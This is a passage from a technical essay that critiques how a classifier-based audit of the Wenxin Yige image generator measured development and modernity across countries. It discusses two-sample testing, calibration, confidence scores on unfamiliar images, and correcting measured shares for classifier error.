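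Ye carried out this test on each scale without calling it a test. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, point out that analysts carry it out whenever they compare a classifier's accuracy with random guessing. In a simple case with two bell-shaped distributions and a linear classifier, they found that using accuracy detects differences nearly as well as the best direct test, though it may need somewhat more data.

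A generator can pass the test easily. Michel and Näf note that two samples hardly ever come from exactly the same distribution, so with enough data a good classifier will find even a tiny difference. Even the images for "modern city" and "modern cities" would probably not have exactly the same distribution. The limit on TV is more useful than a significant result because it gives some measure of how large the difference is.

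A classifier can also rely on a difference that nobody meant to study. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained classifiers to separate real photographs of bedrooms and faces from the output of GANs, an older type of generator. Classifiers that worked directly on pixels were almost perfect for every generator, however good its pictures looked, because all the generated images contained faint checkerboard patterns. When the researchers instead described each image with features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, the scores separated better generators from worse ones. Ye's classifiers could have used a colour cast that appeared only with the word "traditional", but not a pattern common to all of Wenxin Yige's output, since both sets of anchors would contain it.

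### High accuracy without understanding

A program could have two folders of photographs and return a random one from the first folder if the prompt contains "modern", or from the second if it contains "traditional". As long as no photograph is in both folders, TV is 1 and the best classifier scores 100%, more than either of Ye's. Whoever filled the folders may have understood modernity, but the program only matches a word to a folder. The photographs don't need to show cities, and would be even easier to classify if one folder contained goldfish and the other bicycles.

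Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a more elaborate version of this program, a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would by looking up its replies in a store of possible conversations. Block held that the machine is not intelligent, and concluded that internal processes are relevant to whether a system is intelligent. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes this conclusion and argues that the machine falls short in its linguistic behaviour.

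The folder program fails on either view. It needs only two folders because the test has only two prompts, whereas Block's machine needs an astronomically large store to get through an hour of open conversation. The program could not meet a request for "a modern harbour at night", while Wenxin Yige, which composes new pictures, would probably produce something suitable. That would count in Wenxin Yige's favour, but the evidence would come from the extra prompt, and the accuracy on the original two would not change.

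Accuracy can fall as a generator's pictures become more realistic. Poor cities have some new towers, and rich ones have some run-down districts. If a generator drew this variety, its two sets of pictures would overlap and accuracy would drop. Accuracy would be 100% for a generator that drew the same slum and the same shopping street every time. Ye's classifier labelled seven pictures of underdeveloped cities as developed. Those labels may be mistakes, or the pictures may be some of the least stereotyped in the set.

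Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they train classifiers on brain activity. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) criticises the widespread assumption that if a classifier can extract some information from a pattern of activity, the pattern probably represents that information. It argues that researchers rarely know which information the classifier used. In brain scans, for example, classifiers identify visual motion better from V1, an early visual area, than from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion; one study reports accuracies of 86% and 65%. Ranking the two areas by accuracy would wrongly suggest that V1 is the one specialised for motion. Unlike these brain classifiers, Ye's classifiers had no access to internal activity.

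### Low accuracy without ignorance

The inequality TV ≥ 2a − 1 gives only a lower bound on TV. At 50% accuracy, that bound is zero, which every pair of distributions satisfies, including pairs that do not overlap.

A low score can be the result of a poor classifier. *Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2025) illustrates this with two clouds of points, one slightly to the right of the other. The best dividing line is vertical and would classify about 60% of the points correctly. A horizontal line would do no better than chance, even though the clouds are just as far apart. An image classifier that responds mainly to colour could similarly miss a difference in building height.

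Counting right and wrong answers also discards information in the classifier's scores. Michel and Näf simulated two samples of 10,000 points that differed in only about 1% of cases. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, the classifier's labels showed no detectable difference. At 0.7, 75 points from the altered sample scored above the cutoff, compared with 13 from the other, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. An accuracy test could likewise miss a generator that added lanterns to one "traditional" street in a hundred. Bansal and colleagues avoid the cutoff by comparing how the scores rank, and show that even a badly trained classifier can then provide a valid and often sensitive test.

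The sample may also be too small. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the test's sensitivity, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% has about a 26% chance of producing a significant result on 100 test images and about a 94% chance on 1,000.

Even a perfect classifier and an unlimited sample could not rule out that the generator can draw the attribute but does not do so when prompted in the ordinary way. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) observed this in small diffusion models in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which were not in the training data. A separate classifier checked the size and colour of the results. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. But when the researchers adjusted the part of the model's internal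 signal that represented colour, all five runs could produce small blue circles from about 6,000 steps.

Between those two points, an auditor who looked only at the pictures would have concluded that the models could not combine the two properties. Exaggerating the colour in the input worked about as early as the internal adjustment, so an auditor without access to the network might have found the ability by trying stronger prompts. Park and colleagues found the same with photographs of faces. In two million training steps, one model never learned to draw women with hats on request, but it drew them when the researchers intervened on its internal representations. These were small models trained for the experiment, and the study does not show how often large commercial generators have such hidden abilities.

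Ritchie and colleagues report a similar result in brain research. A classifier using brain scans of macaque monkeys failed to identify individual faces from activity in certain regions, although recordings from single neurons show that those regions strongly represent facial identity.

### Images outside both anchor sets

The discussion so far concerns the anchor images, but Ye's findings about countries depend on the target images. These come from different prompts and have their own distributions, so accuracy measured on the anchor images does not necessarily apply to them.

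Accuracy depends only on how the classifier labels pictures that at least one of the two anchor prompts can produce. A picture that neither prompt can produce has probability zero under both, p(x) = q(x) = 0, so reversing the classifier's label for every such picture would not change its accuracy.

Suppose 40 of a country's 100 pictures resemble the anchors, and the classifier correctly labels 10 of them "modern". The other 60 show dirt roads between market stalls, which appear in neither anchor set. Depending on how the classifier labels those 60, the country could score anywhere from 10% to 70% modern, and any of these scores is compatible with 97% accuracy on the anchors. In practice, a trained network labels the 60 by extending the pattern it learned from the anchors, but accuracy on held-out anchors doesn't measure whether that pattern is a sensible way to classify such roads.

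This matters most for countries with middling scores, such as those in Latin America, which Ye describes as moderately developed. Their pictures might show a mixture of rich and poor streets, or they might mostly show streets that resemble neither set of anchors, with the labels depending on something incidental such as vegetation or road width.

A two-sample test could have helped to separate these explanations. Ye already had enough pictures to train another classifier to distinguish a country's pictures from the anchors. High accuracy would have shown that the country's pictures contain something the anchors lack, and so which countries needed a closer look. The labels could still have been right, since the extra feature might be harmless, such as the script on shop signs. A third option, "neither", would also have helped if the classifier had examples of such pictures to learn from.

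### The best defence of the inference

A defender of Ye's reasoning can start from the narrower claim that Wenxin Yige must carry some information about a prompt's wording through to the picture. The prompts for rich and poor cities differ only in whether the cities are "developed" or "underdeveloped". If that difference had no effect on Wenxin Yige's output, both prompts would produce the same distribution of pictures, and no classifier could do better than chance on new ones. The probability of getting at least 93 out of 100 right by guessing is about 1 in 10²⁰.

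That conclusion is sound and somewhat informative, because a generator could easily have drawn the same generic city with or without the abstract phrase "economically underdeveloped". The argument also holds whatever the classifier's weaknesses. Michel and Näf rely on a general result that processing two distributions in the same way can never increase the total variation distance between them. A classifier is one such process, so it can miss a difference between the two sets of pictures but cannot create one.

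Test results can also be used to estimate how much information the labels carry about the prompt. Identifying which of two equally likely prompts produced a picture takes one bit, and the folder program's labels carry the full bit. Ye's test results imply about 0.69 bits for the development classifier's labels and 0.83 for the modernity classifier's. The pictures, and the activations that produced them, must carry at least as much as the classifiers' labels. These are estimates from 100 images each, so the second decimal place means little.

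The defence therefore shows that the wording changes most of the pictures in ways a ResNet-50 can detect, but not that the changes concern economic development. The best evidence that they do is the contrast between run-down and orderly streets, which Ye found by looking at the pictures.

The defence also does not extend to the country results. The information measured on the anchors is about whether the prompt contained "developed" or "underdeveloped", and the country prompts contain neither word. A generator could respond to both words exactly as Ye found and still draw streets in India without using anything it had learned about either word.

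## What confidence scores measure

Ye's evidence that Wenxin Yige draws too narrow a range of cities comes from the classifiers' confidence scores. Accuracy could not support that claim, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each image's score falls. A score of 0.95 carries more information than the label "developed", but the extra information is about which prompt probably produced the picture. A picture can clearly match one prompt without showing an especially developed city.

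### From logits to probabilities

Engineers call a network's raw scores, before the softmax formula converts them, logits. With two labels, only the difference between the two logits matters. If *z* is the logit for "modern" minus the logit for "traditional", the softmax formula becomes

confidence in "modern" = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

From here on, "logit" means this difference. A logit of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, and as the logit grows, the confidence approaches 1 without reaching it.

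The formula always produces numbers that look like probabilities, but *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) warns that they may not match the true ones. If they do match, the classifier is calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition: at every confidence level *p*, a share *p* of the labels given with that confidence are correct. For example, if a calibrated classifier labels 100 images with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of those labels are right.

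For anchor images, a label is right if it matches the word in the prompt. Let p(x) and q(x) again be the probabilities that "modern cities" and "traditional cities" produce the picture *x*. With equal numbers of anchors from each prompt, the best possible score for "modern" is

p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is the probability that the picture came from the first prompt and not the second. The invented generator in the previous section draws towers for 70% of "modern" pictures and 10% of "traditional" ones, so a classifier that knew only the kind of street would give towers 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875. Every picture of towers would get that score, whether the towers had ten floors or eighty. If the generator started drawing towers more often for "traditional cities", the score would fall, although the picture itself had not changed.

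A classifier can also be calibrated but useless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that a classifier is perfectly calibrated if it returns each label's overall frequency for every input. With balanced anchors, such a classifier would give every picture a score of 0.5.

### The same images with a different spread

Suppose a classifier gives two images logits of 2 and 4. Multiplying or dividing both logits by the same number changes the confidence scores as follows:

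| Logits | First image | Second image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 2 and 4 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Doubled: 4 and 8 | 0.98 | 0.9997 | 0.02 |
| Divided by 4: 0.5 and 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

The images, their labels, their order and the classifier's accuracy are the same in every row. But someone who read the scores as degrees of modernity would see two extremely modern cities in the second row and two mildly modern ones in the third. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) uses the same operation to make faulty classifiers on purpose, dividing the true log-probabilities by 0.5 to get an overconfident model and by 2 to get an underconfident one.

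Longer training can have the same effect as doubling the logits. Training usually minimises a penalty equal to −ln(confidence in the correct label). For a correctly labelled image, the penalty is 0.127 at a logit of 2 and 0.018 at a logit of 4, so training can reduce it by increasing the logits even when every label is already right. Guo and colleagues give this explanation for overconfidence in large networks, and they observed the effect in a 110-layer ResNet. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the penalty rose because its probability estimates got worse.

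Ye's 100 passes through the training images could have caused a lot of this kind of stretching. The paper reports no calibration test, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Development on a line

Calibration would not turn the score into a degree of development. To see why, suppose that development really were a single quantity, which places every picture somewhere on a line. The prompt "economically underdeveloped cities" produces pictures centred on −1, and "economically developed cities" produces pictures centred on +1. Both sets follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a picture at position *x*, the logit of a perfect classifier is the logarithm of the ratio between the two curves:

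z = [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2σ² = 2x / σ².

A picture at 0.5 is halfway between the middle of the line and the typical "developed" picture. If σ is 1, its logit is 1 and its score is 0.73, but if σ is 0.5, its logit is 4 and its score is 0.98.

The picture shows the same city both times, but the anchors within each set are more alike when σ is smaller. So if a generator draws nearly the same slum and nearly the same shopping street every time, the scores of all other pictures move towards 0 and 1. Recalibration cannot remove this effect, because both classifiers in this example are already perfectly calibrated.

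On this line, σ affects accuracy as well as scores. The best possible classifier would label 84% of the anchors correctly with σ at 1 and 98% with σ at 0.5. Ye's test accuracies of 93% and 97% would correspond to a σ of about 0.68 for development and 0.53 for modernity. On those assumptions, a picture halfway between the middle and the upper anchors would score 0.90 for "developed" but 0.97 for "modern", so the same score on Ye's two scales would stand for different positions.

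### Does a narrow range of scores mean a narrow range of cities?

Ye treats the range from 0 to 1 as the full spectrum of development or modernity, so a country whose scores cover only a small part of that range appears to lack variety.

Two invented countries show how this can go wrong. With σ at 0.5, their scores would be:

| | Positions of its cities on the line | Confidence in "developed" |
|---|---|---|
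| Country A | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.98 to 0.99999 |
| Country B | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.88 |

Country A's cities are twice as varied as Country B's, but Country A's confidence scores cover 2% of the range and Country B's cover 76%. By Ye's reasoning, we would wrongly conclude that the generator had stereotyped Country A rather than Country B.

High accuracy makes some of this crowding unavoidable. If a classifier with 97% accuracy is calibrated, its average confidence in the labels it chooses is also 0.97, so at most 30% of the anchor images can score between 0.1 and 0.9. A classifier that separates its anchors well leaves most of the supposed spectrum nearly empty, and country images that resemble the anchors will also score near 0 or 1.

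Ye's inference is more reasonable for scores that bunch in the middle. Scores from 0.4 to 0.6 correspond to logits from about −0.4 to 0.4, whereas scores from 0.98 upwards correspond to every logit above about 3.9. If all of a country's images score between 0.4 and 0.6, the classifier has detected little difference between them. This could apply to the modernity scores for China and Japan. The classifier labelled 30–40% of their images modern, so their scores lie on both sides of 0.5, and if they form a single narrow band, it must be around the middle. Even then, the images could differ in ways that do not affect the logit. Ye's general claim also covers scores that bunch at the ends.

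### How well calibrated are image classifiers?

To measure calibration, researchers sort test images into bins by confidence. In each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of correct labels. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where *n_b* is the number of images in bin *b* and *n* is the total.

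Guo and colleagues found calibration errors of 4% to 10% for most of the networks and datasets they tested. A small five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, but a 110-layer ResNet was much too confident. Its calibration error was 16.5% on photographs of 100 kinds of object. A ResNet-50, the design Ye used, had a calibration error of 9.2% on photographs of 200 bird species.

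Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number *T*, chosen to give the lowest average penalty on validation images. A *T* above 1 lowers the confidence scores, and a *T* below 1 raises them. The last row of the logit table above uses *T* = 4. The method cut the error from 9.2% to 1.9% for the bird classifier, and to 1.3% for the 110-layer ResNet, without changing any labels.

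*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer designs were both more accurate and better calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found that a still newer group had confidence scores that were too low. ConvNeXt, one of this group, was right on 86.2% of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, but had a calibration error of 9.4%. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a calibration error of only 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error to 1.6%.

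Current image classifiers are therefore not generally overconfident. Ye's ResNet-50 belongs to the older, overconfident family, but the size of the training set also affects calibration. Hekler and colleagues retrained several designs on four medical image collections. The smallest had 780 ultrasound images and two labels, similar to Ye's 1,000 anchors and two labels. The ranking from ImageNet did not hold, since ResNet and ConvNeXt were better calibrated than the transformers on all four collections. Temperature scaling also helped less on three of them than it had on web photographs. Ye would have had to measure the calibration of these particular classifiers to know whether they were overconfident.

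The 100 test images per scale are too few to measure calibration, since using 15 bins, as Guo and colleagues did, would leave fewer than seven images per bin on average. But the word in the prompt serves as each anchor image's label, so Ye could have generated a few thousand more without paying anyone to label them.

A single temperature also cannot correct a classifier that favours one label. Ye's development classifier erred only towards "developed", so its logits may be too high for every image. Dividing them by *T* leaves every image on the same side of 0.5. Platt scaling, an older method, rescales the logits and adds an offset, which can move images across that boundary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case in which that offset is zero. It adds that overconfidence sometimes differs between labels or kinds of input, in which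 case one temperature is not enough.

### Confidence on unfamiliar images

Everything so far concerns anchors, which have a correct answer. A picture made from the prompt for Japanese cities came from neither anchor prompt, so a set of such pictures has no true share from "modern cities" to check the scores against. Ovadia and colleagues face the same difficulty with images that belong to none of a classifier's labels, and they report the classifier's confidence on those images but not its calibration error.

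A classifier can assign very high confidence to images far from its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a broad class of networks that includes standard ResNets. When almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number, the confidence in one label approaches 1, because far from the training data the network behaves like a straight-line function and its logits keep growing. Likewise, on the line of development with σ at 1, a picture at position 5 scores 0.99995 for "developed", although the "developed" prompt would almost never produce it. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because a logit that grows without limit still does so after division by *T*.

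Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to pictures. Hein and colleagues therefore ran experiments too. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and measured its average confidence in whichever label it chose. They also trained a second version that learned to spread its confidence evenly over the ten labels when the input was noise:

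| Images | Ordinary training | Trained to be unsure about noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Photographs of other kinds of object | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |

Confidence spread evenly over ten labels would be 0.1 for each. The ordinary network was more confident about noise than about house numbers or classrooms. The special training worked on noise and house numbers but did not help with photographs that looked more like the training images. Ye's country pictures are like those photographs because they are street views from the same generator as the anchors, with content the anchors may lack.

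Milder changes also worsen calibration. Ovadia and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs under 80 distortions, such as blur of increasing strength. Its median calibration error across the distortions was 10.2%. Temperature scaling, with *T* chosen on undistorted photographs, reduced the median to 7.2%. An ensemble, which averages the scores of ten separately trained networks, had a median error of 3.2%.

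Temperature scaling can worsen the calibration of some newer networks on changed inputs. Hekler and colleagues found that such inputs tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which harms an overconfident network but partly corrects an underconfident one. On a newly collected version of ImageNet, the calibration error of the older designs rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points, while that of the newer ones fell by 2.2 to 3.7. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence that made this improvement possible. On the most heavily distorted images, the calibration error of one newer network, EVA, was 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without any correction.

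Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and studied their calibration under shifts such as a different scanner or a different part of the world. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. For single classifiers, adding unrelated texture images to those used to choose the temperature also helped, at about one for every ten ordinary images, but it often worsened calibration on familiar images. An auditor of country images could use both methods with little effort, but would not have correct labels to check the results against, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues did.

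Confident errors on changed images may come partly from the features a classifier uses. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) links these errors to unstable fine detail, such as image noise that a network uses instead of shape to recognise a vehicle. Discouraging the use of such detail reduced calibration error by 40% on a set of tissue images.

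*Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) examines classifiers that separate real from generated images. Their logits shift systematically in one direction when the test images differ from the training images. The proposed correction adds a constant to every logit, because dividing by a temperature cannot undo a shift. A similar shift in an audit could change a whole country's classification from "traditional" to "modern". Researchers can choose the constant for a detector using a few images they know to be real or generated, but an auditor would first have to decide by some other means which images of the country count as modern.

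Replacing the classifier with a vision-language model, as *GeoDiv* does, still leaves open what the confidence score measures. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) notes that general-purpose vision-language models consistently show poor agreement between confidence and accuracy. These models also answer in free text, so it is unclear which number should count as the confidence.

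### What a score near 0.5 can mean

A picture at position 0 on the line scores 0.5, but a real picture can get that score for other reasons, so a score of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the city is at a middling level of development.

A picture with mixed content, such as an office tower behind a lane of old houses, might be about equally likely under both prompts. The correct probability is then about 0.5, which shows that the evidence for the two prompts balances, not that the city is halfway between rich and poor.

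A score near 0.5 may also mean that the picture is unfamiliar. A dirt road between market stalls might contain few of the features the classifier learned, leaving the logit near 0. Hein and colleagues' results show that unfamiliar images can also get high scores, so looking only at scores near 0.5 would miss many of them. The extra classifier and the "neither" label suggested in the previous section would be better checks. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, with a suitable extra class, confidence in the original labels cannot become arbitrarily high far from the training data. The proof is about inputs very far from that data, and a picture of an unusual street may not be far enough away.

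Finally, the classifier may be uncertain because 700 training images were not enough to determine how it should treat some feature, such as brick apartment blocks. Retraining it from different starting weights could then change a picture's score from 0.2 to 0.8. An ensemble of these classifiers would reveal the disagreement if the auditor kept their separate scores. The average alone would hide it, because 0.2 and 0.8 average to 0.5, the same as for a mixed picture that every classifier scores at 0.5.

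### Alternatives to the confidence score

The simplest alternative is to report logits. On the line with σ at 0.5, Country A's logits run from 4 to 12 and Country B's from −2 to 2. These ranges are 8 and 4 wide, which correctly shows that Country A is twice as varied. Longer training might double both widths, but their ratio would stay the same. Logits therefore allow a fairer comparison between countries scored by the same classifier, but not between classifiers.

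The comparison works because the logit on the line rises evenly with development. In a real network, the first skyscraper in a picture might raise the logit by 3 and the second might not raise it at all. The similarity score in *Exposing Blindspots* avoids the crowding that softmax causes, but it has the same weakness, because a difference of 0.05 doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in modernity.

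Ranks are even safer for comparing countries. Stretching the logits does not change the order of the images, so an auditor could report that a random picture of Japan outranks a random picture of India 80% of the time. But ranks discard the distances between scores, so they cannot show whether a country's images lack variety. A hundred pictures of nearly identical streets would be ranked from 1 to 100, just as a hundred pictures of very different streets would.

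Ensembles reduce the influence of any single training run. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit. Roschewitz and colleagues got their best results on changed images by calibrating each member before averaging. But members trained on the same anchors share whatever stereotypes those anchors contain. An ensemble of perfect classifiers on the line would still give the picture at 0.5 a score of 0.98 when σ is 0.5.

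The units for measuring development would have to come from human ratings. People could rate a sample of pictures from 1 to 5, and the auditor could fit a curve that converts logits into ratings. Where raters disagree, the curve should predict the spread of their answers as well as the average. Ordinary calibration to a single correct label may not achieve this. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) tests temperature scaling against the full distribution of human labels and finds it insufficient.

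### What would support Ye's claim about variety

If the scale were fitted to human ratings, a narrow range of scores would mean that people see the pictures as similarly developed. Auditors would have to fit the scale on country images as well as anchors, because logits may relate to ratings differently in the two sets. A calibrated probability of the prompt would improve on Ye's raw scores, but it would still give varied cities nearly the same score when they fall close to 0 or 1.

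Real photographs of the same countries would provide the missing comparison. If photographs of Indian streets covered ratings from 1 to 5 and the generated ones only from 2 to 3, the scale alone could not explain the difference. The photographs would need to come from many neighbourhoods, including ones that tourists rarely visit. The auditor would also have to check the scale separately on photographs, since a classifier trained only on Wenxin Yige's pictures may produce unreliable logits for them.

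Ye could test how much of the result depends on one classifier by training ten classifiers on each scale, with different starting weights and fresh anchors, and reporting the width of each country's range in all ten. If a country's range was narrow in one run and wide in the next, its width would provide no evidence about the generator.

The photographs could also be evidence against the claim, as they partly were for apparent wealth in *GeoDiv*. A generator's images can show a narrow range of wealth and still be close to what photographs show.

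## Experiments in which the true answer is known

Auditors usually can't check the percentages they report, because nobody knows what share of a generator's pictures have the attribute. They can estimate that share by having people label a large sample by hand, then compare the classifier's count with theirs. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) did this for generated faces in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*. A classifier with about 97% accuracy got the share of female faces wrong by three percentage points, and one with 86% accuracy was wrong by eleven.

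### Hand-labelled faces

The researchers collected about 9,000 images from each of two GANs, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, both trained on photographs of celebrities to generate faces, and about 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion. Four paid workers labelled each image for gender, and the GAN images also for black hair, and the researchers used the majority label. Workers could also answer "unidentifiable", which led the researchers to discard 3% of the GAN images and 1% of the Stable Diffusion images.

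Four networks trained on photographs then classified random batches of 400 GAN images, and the researchers averaged the results over 30 batches, as earlier studies had done. By the hand labels, 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces were female. The classifiers gave these results:

| Classifier | Female faces labelled correctly | Male faces labelled correctly | Measured female share | Error | Corrected share | Remaining error |
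|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 4.98% | 63.8% | 0.62% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.2% | 97.6% | 59.6% | 7.17% | 63.4% | 1.25% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 97.5% | 60.7% | 5.45% | 63.7% | 0.78% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 53.2% | 17.13% | 63.6% | 0.93% |

The errors are relative to the true share, so an error of 4.98% is a gap of 3.2 percentage points from a true share of 64.2%. The errors for hair colour and for the other GAN fall within the same range, from 4.98% to 17.13%.

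### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Of 1,000 StyleGAN2 images, about 642 show female faces and 358 show male faces. ResNet-18 mislabels 5.3% of the female faces as male (about 34) and 1.7% of the male faces as female (about 6). It therefore counts about 614 female faces, or 61%, which is 28 too few.

The error in the measured share depends on the difference between the two kinds of mistake, which average accuracy does not measure. For hair colour in StyleGAN2 images, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 both averaged about 88% accuracy, but their errors in the share were 6.84% and 11.98%. VGG-16 had the lowest average accuracy of the four classifiers, 84%, but the smallest error in the share, 6.22%, because its mistakes in the two directions came closer to cancelling out.

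A classifier can misreport the share of images in each class even if its error rates for the two classes are equal. If it mislabels 10% of each class and the true share of one class is 90%, it misses nine images of that class in every hundred and wrongly adds one, so it reports 82%. The mistakes cancel exactly only when the true share is 50%. Otherwise, the reported share is closer to 50% than the true share is.

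### Deriving the correction

Let π be the true share of images in the class that the auditor is counting. The true positive rate, *t*, is the proportion of those images that the classifier labels correctly. The false positive rate, *f*, is the proportion of the other images that it wrongly puts in the class. On average, the classifier then reports

measured share = πt + (1 − π)f.

Subtracting *f* from both sides leaves π(t − f) on the right, so

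π = (measured share − f) / (t − f).

For ResNet-18 and gender, the corrected share is (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017), or 0.638. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Teo and colleagues call their version CLEAM. After correction, the largest error for either GAN on either attribute was 1.83%. Correction also narrows the range of shares in the table from 53.2%–61.0% to 63.4%–63.8%.

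In a test on whether faces looked attractive, the correction reduced the average error from 12.4% to 2.0%. Two methods of calibrating the confidence scores did not reduce it. Temperature scaling left the error at 12.4% because it doesn't change any labels, and Platt scaling raised it to 14.5%.

Dividing by t − f also enlarges the sampling error. For VGG-16 and gender, t − f is 0.72, which makes the margin of error about 1.4 times as wide. If a classifier only guesses, t = f and the formula is undefined because it divides by zero.

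Teo and colleagues also use their results to question earlier work on fairer generators, which had reported improvements of 0.32%, 0.75% and 2.35%, all smaller than the smallest measurement error they found for the GANs. This comparison is too harsh, because if the classifier's error rates are the same for two generators, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by the classifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. That makes the difference smaller but doesn't change its direction. When Teo and colleagues re-tested one method, it lowered the measured share from 72.7% to 68.0% and the corrected share from 73.8% to 69.0%, so the correction changed the improvement only from 4.7 points to 4.8. Improvements as small as 0.32% may still be sampling error, but the classifier's inaccuracy alone is no reason to dismiss them.

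### Mixtures with a known share

A researcher cannot tell a GAN to make exactly 80% of its faces female. Teo and colleagues therefore built a "pseudo-generator", which draws real photographs at random from a collection with a chosen mix. They set the true share anywhere from 50% to 90% and tried gender, hair, cats and dogs, and two harder attributes, youth and attractiveness. The classifier for youth labelled 74.9% of one class and 85.2% of the other correctly. For the first of those classes, the results were:

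| True share | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 60% | 51.0% | 59.5% |
| 70% | 57.0% | 69.8% |
| 80% | 63.0% | 80.4% |
| 90% | 69.0% | 90.5% |

An auditor using the raw figures would have reported a generator's 90% majority as 69%. The attractiveness classifier had nearly the same average accuracy as the youth classifier (79% against 80%), but its two error rates were closer together. Its average error was 12.69%, compared with 17.63% for youth.

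When the true share is 50% and the error rates are balanced, the errors cancel out and no correction is needed. For hair, the raw figure in this case was 50.0% and the corrected figure was 50.4%.

This is a favourable test. The photographs were new to the classifiers but came from the same collections as those used to measure the error rates, so those rates were almost certain to hold.

### Four ways to ask for a person

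For Stable Diffusion, the researchers used four prompts that all began "A photo with the face of" and differed only in the last words. They classified the images with CLIP, which compares images with texts.

| End of the prompt | Female share by hand labels | Female share by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| an individual | 18.6% | 20.3% |
| one person | 22.6% | 24.1% |
| a human being | 26.2% | 27.7% |
| a person | 54.8% | 55.6% |

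CLIP's average accuracy was 98.7%, but its relative error for the prompt "an individual" was 9.14%. It misclassified 2.5% of male faces as female, and because most of the faces were male, these errors added almost two percentage points to the estimated female share. The correction lowered the average error over the four prompts from 5.75% to 0.44%.

The classifier's error is much smaller than the effect of the prompt's wording. Replacing "an individual" with "a person" changed the true female share by 36 percentage points. In some pairs of images made from the same starting noise, the pose stayed the same but the gender changed. None of the four phrases is obviously neutral, so no single female share describes how Stable Diffusion draws "people".

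Ye used one wording per country, and one for each end of each scale. "Towns in Kenya" or "a street in Kenya" might have given quite different shares from the prompt in the study. But generators are not always so sensitive to wording. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, tried near-synonyms such as "sad" and "unhappy" in prompts for portraits and got similar mixes of gender, race and age. It is unknown whether wording matters for city pictures, but it would be easy to test.

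### The Wenxin Yige figures after correction

For Ye's development classifier, the test results give a *t* of 1.00 and an *f* of 7/50, or 0.14. A country with a measured share of 50% then has a corrected share of

(0.50 − 0.14) / (1.00 − 0.14) = 0.42.

The same calculation for the ranges in the study gives:

| Countries | Measured as developed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries, apart from Japan | over 80% | over 77% |
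| China and Japan | 75–80% | 71–77% |
| Latin America | 50–75% | 42–71% |
| Other Asian countries and Africa | under 50% | under 42% |

On the other scale, *t* is 0.94 and *f* is 0, so the correction divides each share by 0.94. This raises the modern shares for China and Japan from 30–40% to 32–43%.

These changes do not undermine the ranking of countries. They slightly increase the contrast, turning a gap of 30 points on the development scale into one of about 35.

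The corrected figures are much less precise than they look, because *f* was estimated from 50 images. The 95% interval for 7 out of 50 is about 7% to 26%, which alone puts the corrected share for a measured 50% anywhere from 32% to 46%. The measured share also has sampling error. With 100 images per country, the range around 50% is about 40% to 60%. Combining both sources of error gives a corrected share of roughly 27% to 54%. Teo and colleagues could treat their error rates as fixed because they measured them on large sets of photographs. Ye could come close to that with 1,000 new test images from the "underdeveloped" prompt, enough to estimate *f* to within about two points.

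### Do the error rates carry over?

More test images would not help if the classifier makes mistakes at a different rate on the country pictures, because the formula uses error rates from the test images to correct the count made on the country pictures.

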